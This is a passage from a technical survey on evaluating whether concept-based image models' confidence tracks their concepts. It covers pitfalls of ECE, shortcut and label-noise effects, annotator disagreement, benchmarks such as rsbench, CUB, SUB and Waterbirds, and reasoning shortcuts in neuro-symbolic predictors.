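The base-rate detector has an ECE of zero for the same reason as the forecaster who always announces a 30% chance of rain, and its accuracy is 90%. Anyone who chose by ECE alone would prefer it to the third detector, which finds 70% of the cases. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of a similar case, in which a predictor that is always highly confident gets a low ECE because most answers are right anyway. When a concept is rare, even a detector that always outputs zero gets a low ECE. If the concept is present in 1% of images, that detector's ECE is only 0.01.

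Accuracy and F1 depend only on which side of 0.5 each probability falls, so they cannot distinguish the second detector from the third. The Brier score and log loss can, because they depend on both calibration and sharpness. Their values mean little without a reference point, which the base-rate detector provides. Its Brier score is $\pi(1-\pi)$ for a concept with frequency $\pi$, or 0.09 here.

Low concept scores don't show which concepts the model mistakes for which others. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model predicts each concept for each true one. It also computes "concept collapse", the share of concepts that the model never predicts. On a task of adding handwritten digits, one model had an F1 of 0.94 on the sums but 0.06 on the digits,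 and the matrix showed that it predicted only about half of the ten digits.

### How a low overall error conceals a shortcut

Suppose a detector for collapsed lungs answers with 0.97 confidence on each of 1,000 X-rays. The shortcut is the chest drain, whose presence or absence agrees with the gold label on 950 X-rays (aligned) and disagrees with it on 50 (conflicting).

| X-rays | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
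|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 950 | 0.97 | 97% | 0 |
| Conflicting | 50 | 0.97 | 10% | 0.87 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.97 | 93% | 0.04 |

On the conflicting X-rays, the detector is almost certain and almost always wrong, but its overall concept ECE is 0.04, which would pass as good calibration in most papers. The overall gap is small because it equals the gap on conflicting images (0.87) multiplied by their share of all images (0.05). If only 1% of the images conflicted, the overall gap would be below 0.01.

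Recalibration makes the problem harder to see. Temperature scaling on these images would lower every confidence to 0.927 and bring the ECE to zero, but the gap on conflicting images would still be 0.83. The overall Brier score would fall only from 0.070 to 0.068. Before scaling, the 50 conflicting images account for more than half of the total log loss, but the total alone does not show this.

Gold labels can expose a shortcut only if the test set includes images where the concept appears without the shortcut feature, or the reverse. If every collapsed lung in the test set has a drain and no healthy one does, a classifier that detects only drains can reach 100% accuracy, an F1 of 1 and a concept ECE of zero, because the gold labels for collapsed lungs are identical to labels for drains. Similarly, gold labels reveal that a driving network has swapped pedestrians and red lights only if some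 images show one without the other.

### Small groups

Conflicting images are usually rare, and binned estimates from few images are unreliable. If a perfectly calibrated detector has five images in a bin at confidence 0.8, its accuracy on them differs from 0.8 by 0.13 on average, purely by chance. The average difference is 0.045 with 50 images and 0.014 with 500. These differences add up in the ECE, so fifty conflicting images spread over ten bins can produce a sizeable ECE even for a perfectly calibrated detector.

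For a small group, it is better to use a single bin and report an interval. In the 1,000-image example, 5 right answers out of 50 give a 95% interval for accuracy of roughly 4% to 21%, so the gap is at least 0.76. Fifty images are enough to establish a gap that large, but far too few to show that a gap is below 0.05.

*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) tests the calibration of concept predictions with ECCE, a measure that doesn't use bins, because ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. ECCE sorts the predictions by probability, keeps a running total of the differences between outcome and probability, and reports the range of that total. It is still less reliable when the sample is small.

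### Labels that describe the class

The calculations so far assume that the gold labels are right, but in CUB, the most widely used concept dataset, many of them do not describe the image. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species and is the standard test for concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then compute the class label from them. The original annotators judged each photograph separately, but most researchers use a version that replaces those judgements with a majority vote per species. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same concept labels, even if the bird's tail is hidden.

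*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species labels agree with the per-image annotations on only about 82% of image and concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations people were most certain of raised agreement to 84%. In about two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept that the species label marks as absent, for instance because males and females differ.

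Scoring against species-level labels can give the better concept detector the worse calibration score. If the per-image annotations were correct, a detector that reproduced them with full confidence would have a concept ECE of 0.18 against the species labels. A model that recognised the species and looked up its concepts in a table would have an ECE of zero without checking the image for any of them. Species is a perfect shortcut here because every image of a species gets the same concept labels, so no example can conflict with it.

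Saralajew and colleagues report a concept accuracy of about 95% for two standard models trained and tested on species labels, and about 80% on per-image labels. One model restricted to small patches of the photograph drew its evidence for body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the bird's head. In another model, blurring the relevant body part lowered the concept probability by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. The per-image labels are also imperfect, since each comes from a single crowd worker and some describe a bird's body and tail when only its head is visible.

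### Errors and disagreement

Mistakes in the gold labels also distort concept ECE. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, a calibrated detector with confidence $p$ appears overconfident by $\varepsilon(2p-1)$. At a confidence of 0.97, 5% wrong labels create a gap of 0.047, slightly more than the shortcut did in the 1,000-image example. Overall ECE can't be used to distinguish random label errors from a shortcut, but comparing aligned and conflicting images can, because random errors produce the same gap in both. Errors that follow the shortcut are more dangerous. If annotators tend to write "collapsed lung" when they see a drain, the drain detector scores better against those labels.

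*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists tired annotators and subjective judgements among the causes of wrong concept labels. Random cropping during training adds more wrong labels when it cuts the concept out of the image. In some of the paper's tests, mislabelled concepts reduced performance by 25%.

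The usual remedy is to ask several people and combine their answers, either into a majority label or into a soft label, a probability such as 0.7 for seven votes out of ten. A soft label can estimate either how people would label the image or how likely the concept is to be present, and these can differ widely. If nine independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, the winning answer gets about 80% of the votes on average but is right 98% of the time.

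*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found this underconfidence in vote shares across 39 datasets with human annotators. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each annotator's reliability together with the true labels, was overconfident. On a task of judging whether one text follows from another, vote shares had an ECE of 16.9% against the reference labels, and Dawid-Skene had an ECE of 6.8%. So a soft label can be miscalibrated against the true labels, and a detector that matched it perfectly would have the same error.

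### When low confidence is the right answer

A majority label is a poor target if the question has no settled answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of sentences with 100 human votes each on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither. Measured against the majority label, a hypothetical oracle that reproduces the human vote shares exactly had a worse ECE (0.25) than RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, both before temperature scaling (0.14) and after it (0.03). The oracle's ECE was high because it was always right but only about 75% confident on average.

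Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted probabilities $f_c(x)$ with the vote shares $\bar{\pi}_c(x)$ for each input:

$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \bigl|f_c(x) - \bar{\pi}_c(x)\bigr|$$

For a yes-or-no concept, DistCE is the difference between the detector's probability and the share of people who said yes. The oracle scores zero. Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's average from 0.26 to 0.22, so the large drop in ECE brought it only slightly closer to human judgement. DistCE doesn't require bins, but it does require many votes. If 70% of people would say yes and only ten are asked, a perfect detector still has an average DistCE of 0.11. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) addresses this with a measure of ambiguity that separates real disagreement from the effect of having few votes, and lets annotators answer "can't solve".

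Whether a detector's confidence should match the annotators' votes depends on why they disagree. A CT scan can show whether a lung has collapsed. If half the doctors miss a small collapse that is visible on the X-ray, their disagreement is noise, and a better detector should be confident. If the X-ray doesn't show whether the lung has collapsed, the detector should be unsure, even though a CT scan could show it. For a concept such as politeness, there may be no fact that settles the disagreement. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) cites evidence that politeness ratings vary with the annotators' backgrounds, and argues that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects ambiguity in the concept itself. Other concepts depend on the task. Someone sitting at a bus stop may not count as a pedestrian for a system that decides when to brake, but may count for one that measures how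 busy a street is.

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to spread probabilities over the possible values of bird concepts, such as wing colours. These probabilities show which alternatives a person has in mind, whereas a rating of "probably" in the original CUB dataset could mean doubt between two colours or among all of them. The annotators tended to give probabilities too low for unlikely values and too high for likely ones. Most still had a low expected calibration error (ECE), partly because they correctly gave zero to many rare values, such as purple. But the reference labels were averages over each species, so someone rightly unsure about a hidden wing could still appear miscalibrated.

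An image classifier's uncertainty often fails to match disagreement among human annotators. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image classifiers with human votes. The rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24 to 0.35 on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10H), and 0.41 to 0.55 on facial expressions (FER+). On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight models agreed while the annotators did not.

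That last figure is less serious than it sounds, because each image had about 50 annotators and one stray vote counted as disagreement. Most of the models were wrong on only 8 of these 5,044 images. The facial expressions are a better test because each image had at most ten votes and the annotators disagreed much more. There, all eight models agreed on 1,195 images that divided the annotators, and most of the models were wrong on 103 of them. Even so, *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that matching human votes is a separate goal from making good decisions.

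### What a report should contain

A claim that confidence tracks a concept needs at least the following:

- **The origin of the gold labels.** Readers need to know whether people labelled each image or each class, how many annotators judged each image, how often they agreed, and what they did when the relevant part was hidden.
- **Concept ECE for each concept**, with the formula, the bins and the concept's frequency. An average or joint value can accompany these figures but cannot replace them.
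- **The Brier score or log loss**, next to the score of a detector that always outputs the base rate.
- **Confidence and accuracy on aligned and conflicting images separately**, with the number of images and an interval for each group. If the test set has no conflicting images, it cannot support the claim.
- **A test that changes the evidence for the concept and the shortcut one at a time**, for example by blurring a wing.
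- **A comparison with several human votes per image** where the concept is ambiguous, and a statement of whether the target is the fact or the spread of human opinion.

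## Datasets and benchmarks with gold concept labels

Few public datasets have both detailed gold concept labels and test images that separate each concept from its shortcut. Some label concepts but not shortcuts, while Waterbirds and similar datasets label the shortcut and the class but no finer concepts.

### Tasks built around reasoning shortcuts

rsbench is a collection of tasks for models that learn concepts and then reason with them. Bortolotti and colleagues assembled it because datasets with known reasoning shortcuts were scarce, and because concept datasets such as CUB come without logical rules. Each rsbench task has a rule that derives the label from the concepts. Models usually train on the labels alone, and researchers then compare the learned concepts with the gold ones.

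The three arithmetic tasks use handwritten digits. In MNMath, the label is the result of a system of equations. In the other two, the input is a pair of digits and the label is their sum. MNAdd-Half (also called MNIST-Half) uses only some pairs of digits from 0 to 4, and MNAdd-EvenOdd (MNIST-Even-Odd) never pairs an even digit with an odd one. Because some pairs are missing, a network can misread digits and still get the sums right. For example, if the digits 2, 3 and 4 appear only in the sums 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, a network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2 gets both sums right.

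There are three logic tasks:

- **MNLogic** shows a row of handwritten zeros and ones, and the label says whether these bits satisfy a logical formula. Users can supply the formula or let the program draw a random one.
- **Kand-Logic** shows two or three small pictures, each with three coloured shapes. The label says whether the pictures follow the same pattern, for instance whether each contains three different colours. A network can confuse shape with colour when either is enough to give the right answer.
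- **CLE4EVR** shows a rendered three-dimensional scene and asks whether two objects share both colour and shape. If some combinations never occur in training, a network can mistake blue cones for red pyramids and vice versa.

The driving task BDD-OIA has about 23,000 dashcam images labeled for 21 concepts, such as pedestrians and red lights, and rules that relate these concepts to four actions. SDD-OIA has the same concepts and rules but uses rendered street scenes. Its generator picks the actions, then a set of concepts that implies them, and then draws the scene, so researchers can control which combinations appear in the training data.

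Most rsbench tasks allow out-of-distribution tests, which change the combinations of concepts or the rule itself, so that a reasoning shortcut can lead to wrong labels. BDD-OIA does not allow such tests, which is one reason Bortolotti and colleagues built SDD-OIA. SDD-OIA includes a ready-made test in which an ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency.

### Counting shortcuts before training

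rsbench includes a program, countrss, that counts the possible reasoning shortcuts in a task without training a model. Write $\alpha$ for a reading, which assigns to each true combination of concepts the combination that the network reports, and $\beta$ for the rule that turns concepts into a label. A reading fits the training data if it always leads to the right label, so the program counts

$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c) \text{ for every combination } c \text{ in the training data}\}.$$

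The total includes the correct reading, so any number above 1 means that a shortcut exists.

If a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network can predict every training label correctly while misreading these two concepts. Three of their four combinations mean "stop", and the network can read each of these as any of the three. Only the combination with neither means "go", so the network must read it correctly. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27 readings, 26 of them wrong. If the training data never include a pedestrian and a red light together, the network can read that combination as any of the four, and the count rises to 3 × 3 × 4 × 1 = 36.

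Real networks are less free than this, since they often process each concept separately. countrss writes such restrictions as a logical formula and passes it to a solver that counts the solutions. Bortolotti and colleagues report these counts for two rules over three bits:

| Training data | All three bits are 1 (AND) | An odd number of bits are 1 (XOR) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
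| One example | 48 if its label is true, 336 if false | 192 |

These numbers are consistent with 384 possible readings. There are six ways to match the predicted bits to the true ones, and each predicted bit can copy its true bit, invert it, always be 0 or always be 1, which gives 6 × 4³. With complete data, the AND rule leaves only the six reorderings. The XOR rule also allows a network to invert any two bits, which brings the total to 24.

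The method assumes that the image determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the label. It works for every rsbench task except BDD-OIA, although the more complex ones need approximate counting. It shows whether a wrong reading is possible, but not how likely training is to produce one.

### What models learned on rsbench

Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model, ten times each. Two were neuro-symbolic predictors. DeepProbLog is based on probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks are based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The other three were a concept bottleneck model, an ordinary black-box network, and a network built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. The table gives average F1 scores.

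| Model | EvenOdd, sums | EvenOdd, digits | Kand-Logic, label | Kand-Logic, concepts | SDD-OIA, actions | SDD-OIA, concepts | Actions under ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
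| Black-box network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The bottleneck model had the best concept scores on all three tasks, and it was the only one trained with concept labels. It received them for 100 examples in the digit task, 20 in Kand-Logic and about 700 in SDD-OIA. Its label scores were poor on Kand-Logic and SDD-OIA, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to its last layer, a linear function too simple for the rules.

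Concept collapse, the share of concepts that a model never predicts, was a weak warning sign. Logic Tensor Networks had zero collapse on Kand-Logic and a concept F1 of only 0.35, so they predicted every concept but mostly for the wrong inputs.

The concept scores for the black-box network and CLIP are less certain because neither model outputs concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues recovered the concepts with TCAV, which finds a direction in the network's internal activations that separates images with a concept from images without it, then checks whether moving the activations in that direction would raise the network's output. They warn that TCAV can miss concepts the network has learned. This may be why CLIP had the lowest concept score on SDD-OIA even though its performance fell least under the ambulance rule. The ambulance test is also harder to interpret for a black-box network, because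 the network has no separate rule to replace and could fail even if it recognised every concept.

None of these concept metrics uses the model's confidence, so researchers who want a concept ECE must compute it themselves, as Marconato and colleagues did in their BEARS study. They can't do this for the black-box models with TCAV as used here, because it gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability.

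### Bird attributes

CUB-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as wing colour and bill shape. Most research uses 112 of them. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the reduction, which takes a majority vote within each species and then drops attributes found in fewer than ten species. Researchers also often use CUB to try out new checks. For example, *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses it, along with synthetic coloured shapes, to test whether models can swap concept detectors.

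The original data include the positions of 15 body parts. Saralajew and colleagues used these positions to measure how far their patch-based model relied on the bird's head. When they trained it on species labels, its strongest evidence lay near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%, so the bias towards the head was much weaker.

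The 112 attributes are also less predictive of the species than the accuracy of bottleneck models suggests. A classifier given only the per-image attribute labels identified the species 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70% from the photographs. Noise in the labels explains part of this gap, but the models must also get some of their information from outside the named concepts.

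CUB has no conflicting examples for its species labels, but two derived datasets supply some. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which introduced bottleneck models, also presented TravelingBirds, a dataset that pastes each species onto its own type of background and changes the pairing at test time. Bottleneck models relied on the background less than standard models did. An attribute such as a black wing occurs in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so it is less strongly linked to any one of them.

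Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated the 38,400 realistic images in *SUB*, each showing a known species with one wrong attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator prompted for such a bird often produces an ordinary blue jay, so they generated two images side by side, one of the altered species and one of a bird that naturally has the attribute, and kept the two similar during the early steps. A vision-language model and human checkers then removed the failures.

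In a human check, 98.9% of SUB's attribute labels were correct. In CUB, when the species label for one of SUB's attributes was "present", the annotator of the individual photograph agreed only 57.5% of the time. Agreement across all CUB labels, most of which are "absent", was 82%.

A standard bottleneck model predicted 95.9% of the attribute labels correctly on CUB's test photographs. On SUB, it detected the new attribute in 41% of images and reported the original one in 48%. The corresponding figures were 94% and 3% for people, and 46% and 13% for the best model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number.

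Bader and colleagues note that every bottleneck model detected the new attribute less often than chance. This comparison is misleading on its own, because a model that always answers "absent" scores 0% on new attributes and 100% on removed ones, and one of their models did almost exactly that. The standard model's errors are more informative, because it reported the species' usual attribute more often than the one in the image.

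### Synthetic benchmarks for bottleneck models

Concept labels are expensive, and the existing ones have problems that are hard to measure. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used CUB, whose concept labels they described as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective. As an alternative, they offer two data generators in which the true concepts and the rule linking them to the label are known.

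The first generator draws fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. Nine body parts define each robot. The researcher chooses the rule that determines a robot's type, how often each combination of parts occurs, and how sharp the image is. Given the right list of concepts, a bottleneck model classified 84.5% of robots correctly, and 92.0% after a perfect annotator corrected its concepts. An ordinary network reached 88%.

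The result changed when the list of concepts was incomplete. The true rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but in a second experiment the list instead contained the six foot shapes seen in training. The test robots had ten. Even with every listed concept corrected, the bottleneck model reached only 85.7% accuracy, with 77% on robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% on the others. A perfect concept ECE on the listed concepts would not have revealed that the pointy-or-flat concept was missing.

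Skirzyński and colleagues also had CLIP label the training concepts. Correcting the resulting model's concept predictions lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, they rounded the model's concept probabilities to 0 or 1, which lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The label predictor had apparently relied on information beyond the concepts that was encoded in the exact probabilities, which is called leakage.

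Average accuracy on concepts was also a poor guide to how much corrections would help. A language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect ones, but the language model's achieved only 11%, because its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees. This concept needed correction most often, since the detectors identified knees no better than chance. A calibrated detector should output the base rate for a concept that is not visible, and a generator that controls visibility is a good way to test this. The accuracy figures do not show whether these detectors output the base rate.

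In the second generator, the task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. Each of the 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains every digit once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. The models could leave boards to a person, but had to be right on 99% of the boards they labelled. With sharp images, a bottleneck model labelled 80% of the boards, compared with 3% for an ordinary network.

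Blurring the images made each detector only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. If errors were independent, an error rate of 1% per concept would leave 24% of boards with at least one error, and a rate of 3% would leave 56%. The share of boards that the bottleneck model labelled without help fell to 59%.

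### Datasets that label the shortcut

Research on spurious correlations mostly uses datasets with two labels per image, one for the class and one for the shortcut. The concept is usually the class itself.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds by pasting CUB birds onto photographs of land or water. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. They also turned CelebA into a test in which the class is blond or dark hair and the shortcut is gender. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, the smallest group. Colored MNIST gives handwritten digits a colour that predicts the label in training. NICO++ contains images of 60 kinds of object in six kinds of context.

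Conflicting examples are rare in training but can be common in testing. The background matches the bird in only about 51% of Waterbirds evaluation images, according to *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026). The Waterbirds labels are also imperfect, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports separate results for a version with corrected labels.

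The usual score is worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut where it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The score is sensitive to training details. Stopping training early lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 6.7%, but lowered average accuracy only to 93.8%.

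Worst-group accuracy does not measure confidence. If waterbirds on land are the worst group and two models classify 60% of them correctly, both get the same score, even if one is 60% confident on them and the other 99%. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call worst-group accuracy the field's gold standard, but they add expected calibration error (ECE) and other metrics in SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets. They found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower precision (the share of predictions of a class that are correct) on their worst class.

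### Rankings that disagree

Worst-group accuracy does not rank methods consistently across benchmarks. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used published SubpopBench results and found that deep feature reweighting, which refits only the last layer of a trained network on a balanced set of examples, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Across all methods, scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and even scores on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly.

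One explanation is that the datasets test different things. Bell and colleagues measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation by comparing a standard model with one that gives more weight to examples from small groups:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{standard model})}$$

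A high $K$ means that the reweighted model predicts the worst group much better. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 0.80 for Colored MNIST, but −0.47 for NICO++. Yang and colleagues likewise do not list NICO++ as a spurious-correlation dataset. Its training data lacks some combinations of object and context, so a model must classify some objects in contexts where it has never seen them.

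Because $K$ uses predicted probabilities, it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. $K$ is higher when the standard model is confidently wrong about waterbirds on land than when the model makes the same mistakes with less confidence. $K$ is closer to a test of calibration than worst-group accuracy is, but it does not separate overconfidence from ordinary errors.

The reversal between Waterbirds and NICO++ also depends on which results one uses. In the SubpopBench results for models that had no shortcut labels in training or validation, deep feature reweighting came first on both datasets, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++. On NICO++, its 3-point lead over standard training (35.0%) was smaller than the standard deviation of its own score across runs (3.8 points). The evidence that the datasets measure different things is stronger than the evidence for any particular ranking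 of methods.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark: standard training should fail on some groups, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with a similar $K$ should rank methods similarly. Waterbirds and CelebA did well on all three. They still oppose using CelebA, because it reduces gender to two categories assigned by outside annotators. For a new problem, they recommend the method that works best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. This choice beat the method with the best average over all benchmarks on six of eight test datasets.

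These comparisons rely on labels that real applications often lack. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, worked with small datasets and very strong shortcuts, and found that the validation data had too few conflicting examples to choose between models reliably. Yang and colleagues worked mostly with much larger datasets and had more success. When they chose models by worst-class accuracy, which requires no shortcut labels, worst-group accuracy fell by less than 2 points on average.

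### What each dataset supplies

For the rsbench tasks, "conflicting examples" in the table are test cases where misreading the concepts leads to a wrong label.

| Dataset | Concept labels | Shortcut labels | Conflicting examples | Calibration normally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rsbench digit and logic tasks | Yes, for each input | No, but countrss counts possible shortcuts | Yes, in out-of-distribution tests | No |
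| BDD-OIA | Yes, 21 per image | No | No ready-made set | No |
| SDD-OIA | Yes, known from the generator | No, but countrss applies | Yes, including the ambulance test | No |
| CUB | 112, usually one set per species | Species only | None under species labels | No |
| TravelingBirds | As in CUB | Background | Yes | No |
| SUB | The new and the removed attribute | Species | Yes, every image | No |
| Robots and Sudoku | Yes, known from the generator | No separate label, but researchers can set correlations | Researchers can generate them | No |
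| Waterbirds | The class; CUB attributes exist for the same birds | Background | Yes | Rarely |
| CelebA | 40 facial attributes, some subjective | Gender | Yes, but few blond men | Rarely |
| Colored MNIST | The class | Colour | Yes | Rarely |
| NICO++ | The class | Context | Unfamiliar contexts, not a reversed shortcut | Rarely |

No dataset in the table combines natural photographs, concept labels from several annotators per image, a labelled shortcut for each concept, and enough conflicting images to measure calibration on them. SDD-OIA and the robots can supply all of these except natural photographs and real human disagreement. Waterbirds could come close if researchers scored its birds against CUB's original per-image attributes, but each of those labels comes from a single annotator.

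Some of the gap exists because confidence was not reported. SUB has an average of 1,200 images for each new attribute, enough to compare a detector's confidence with its accuracy when the species suggests the wrong answer. Bader and colleagues published the accuracy, and anyone with the models could compute the confidence from the same images.

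## Concepts learned only from task labels

Neuro-symbolic predictors usually have to learn their concepts from task labels and known rules alone. If several interpretations of the concepts fit the labels equally well, high confidence in any one of them is unjustified, but standard training usually produces a network with high confidence in one.

### From concepts to labels

The neural network in such a predictor gives each combination of concepts $c$ a probability $p(c \mid x)$ for the input $x$. In DeepProbLog, the probability of a label $y$ is the total probability of all combinations that the rule $\beta$ turns into $y$:

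$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,\beta(c) = y} p(c \mid x)$$

If the task is to add two digits and the correct sum is 5, training raises the combined probability of (1, 4), (2, 3) and every other pair that adds up to 5. The loss doesn't depend on how the network divides the probability among these pairs.

Other designs use the rule differently. The Semantic Loss penalises a network during training when its concepts contradict the label, then drops the rule and lets the network predict labels directly. Abductive learning starts from the correct label, finds the combination of concepts that fits it and is closest to the network's current answer, and trains the network on that combination as if it were the true one. Marconato and colleagues stress in their survey that changing the architecture is not enough to avoid reasoning shortcuts. The name a programmer gives a variable, such as "pedestrian",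 has no effect on training, so the variable may not respond to pedestrians as the programmer expects.

### The formal definition and the XOR example

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, define a reasoning shortcut under the two assumptions that the counting program countrss also makes: the image determines its concepts, and the concepts determine the label. Their "concept remappings" are the readings $\alpha$ that countrss counts, those with $\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$ for every combination $c$ that occurs in the data. Any remapping that changes at least one combination is a reasoning shortcut.

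XOR is the smallest interesting case. Each input is a pair of handwritten digits, both 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if they differ. Flipping both bits, $\alpha(c_1, c_2) = (1 - c_1, 1 - c_2)$, turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 0) into (1, 1), so the label stays the same. When a single network classifies both images, flipping is the only shortcut, because classifying every digit as 0 or every digit as 1 would give every pair the label 0.

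van Krieken and colleagues trained 20 networks on this task. All 20 learned the labels, but 11 of them read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The flipped networks have almost perfect labels, nearly full confidence and every concept wrong, so their concept ECE is close to 1. For the other nine it is close to 0. The published averages, a concept accuracy of 45% and a concept ECE of 0.55, describe none of the 20.

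### What calibrated confidence would look like

The XOR labels cannot rule out either reading. For a picture of 0 followed by 1, the network should therefore give a probability of 0.5 to (0, 1), 0.5 to (1, 0), and nothing to (0, 0) or (1, 1). In general, confidence should be spread over all the remappings $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$ that fit the data. If $c^*$ is the true combination, this means

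$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \pi_i\, \mathbb{1}[c = \alpha_i(c^*)],$$

where the weights $\pi_i$ add up to 1. Researchers call a model that does this shortcut-aware.

MNIST-Half shows why the spread should differ between concepts. Its training data contain only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 (in either order). The first two fix the meanings of 0 and 1. The other two leave three possible readings:

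| Reading | 2 read as | 3 read as | 4 read as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 |

A shortcut-aware network that weights the readings equally would assign all its probability to one answer for 0 and for 1, and one third to each of three answers for every other digit.

### Why independent concepts cannot express this doubt

Most neuro-symbolic predictors treat the concepts as independent given the image and multiply their probabilities, which makes the sum over combinations much faster to compute. Suppose the true XOR label is 1, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second image show a 1. Then

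$$p(\text{label} = 1) = q_1(1 - q_2) + (1 - q_1)q_2.$$

If a model gives each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1, which is the right value when both digits are uncertain, the label's probability is also 0.5, no better than guessing. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the label's probability is 0.82. It reaches 1 only if one digit is certain to be 1 and the other is certain to be 0. A model that treats the digits as independent therefore can't give the label full probability without also giving full probability to one reading of the digits.

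The same thing happens in the driving example. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light, but the network cannot tell which of the two concepts is present. If it assigns each an independent probability of 0.5, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, even though the car must stop in either case.

van Krieken and colleagues proved how narrow the exceptions are. Take all the combinations that the remappings can produce from one true combination. An independent model can spread its confidence over them only if they consist of some fixed concepts and every possible setting of the remaining ones. A rule whose label equals the first bit and ignores the second satisfies this condition, because the second bit is then completely free. But few people would build a predictor around a concept that never affects the label. If the model must also be able to express every possible weighting,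 there can be at most two combinations, and they must differ in a single concept.

This result responds to *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), in which Faronius and Dos Martires replied to a 2024 paper by van Krieken and colleagues that criticised independence. According to van Krieken and colleagues, Faronius and Dos Martires argued that the 2024 paper had studied an atypical setting, and presented a task on which an independent model learned the concepts while more expressive models did not. In that task, Traffic Lights MNIST, the label is 0 only if both digits are 1. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that the task has no reasoning shortcut. Every pair labelled 0 shows two 1s, so the network learns what a 1 looks like, and then learns 0s by elimination.

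The sceptics also pointed out that languages such as DeepProbLog can represent any distribution. Van Krieken and colleagues agree, but note that this requires extra hidden variables in the program, which the usual benchmarks do not include.
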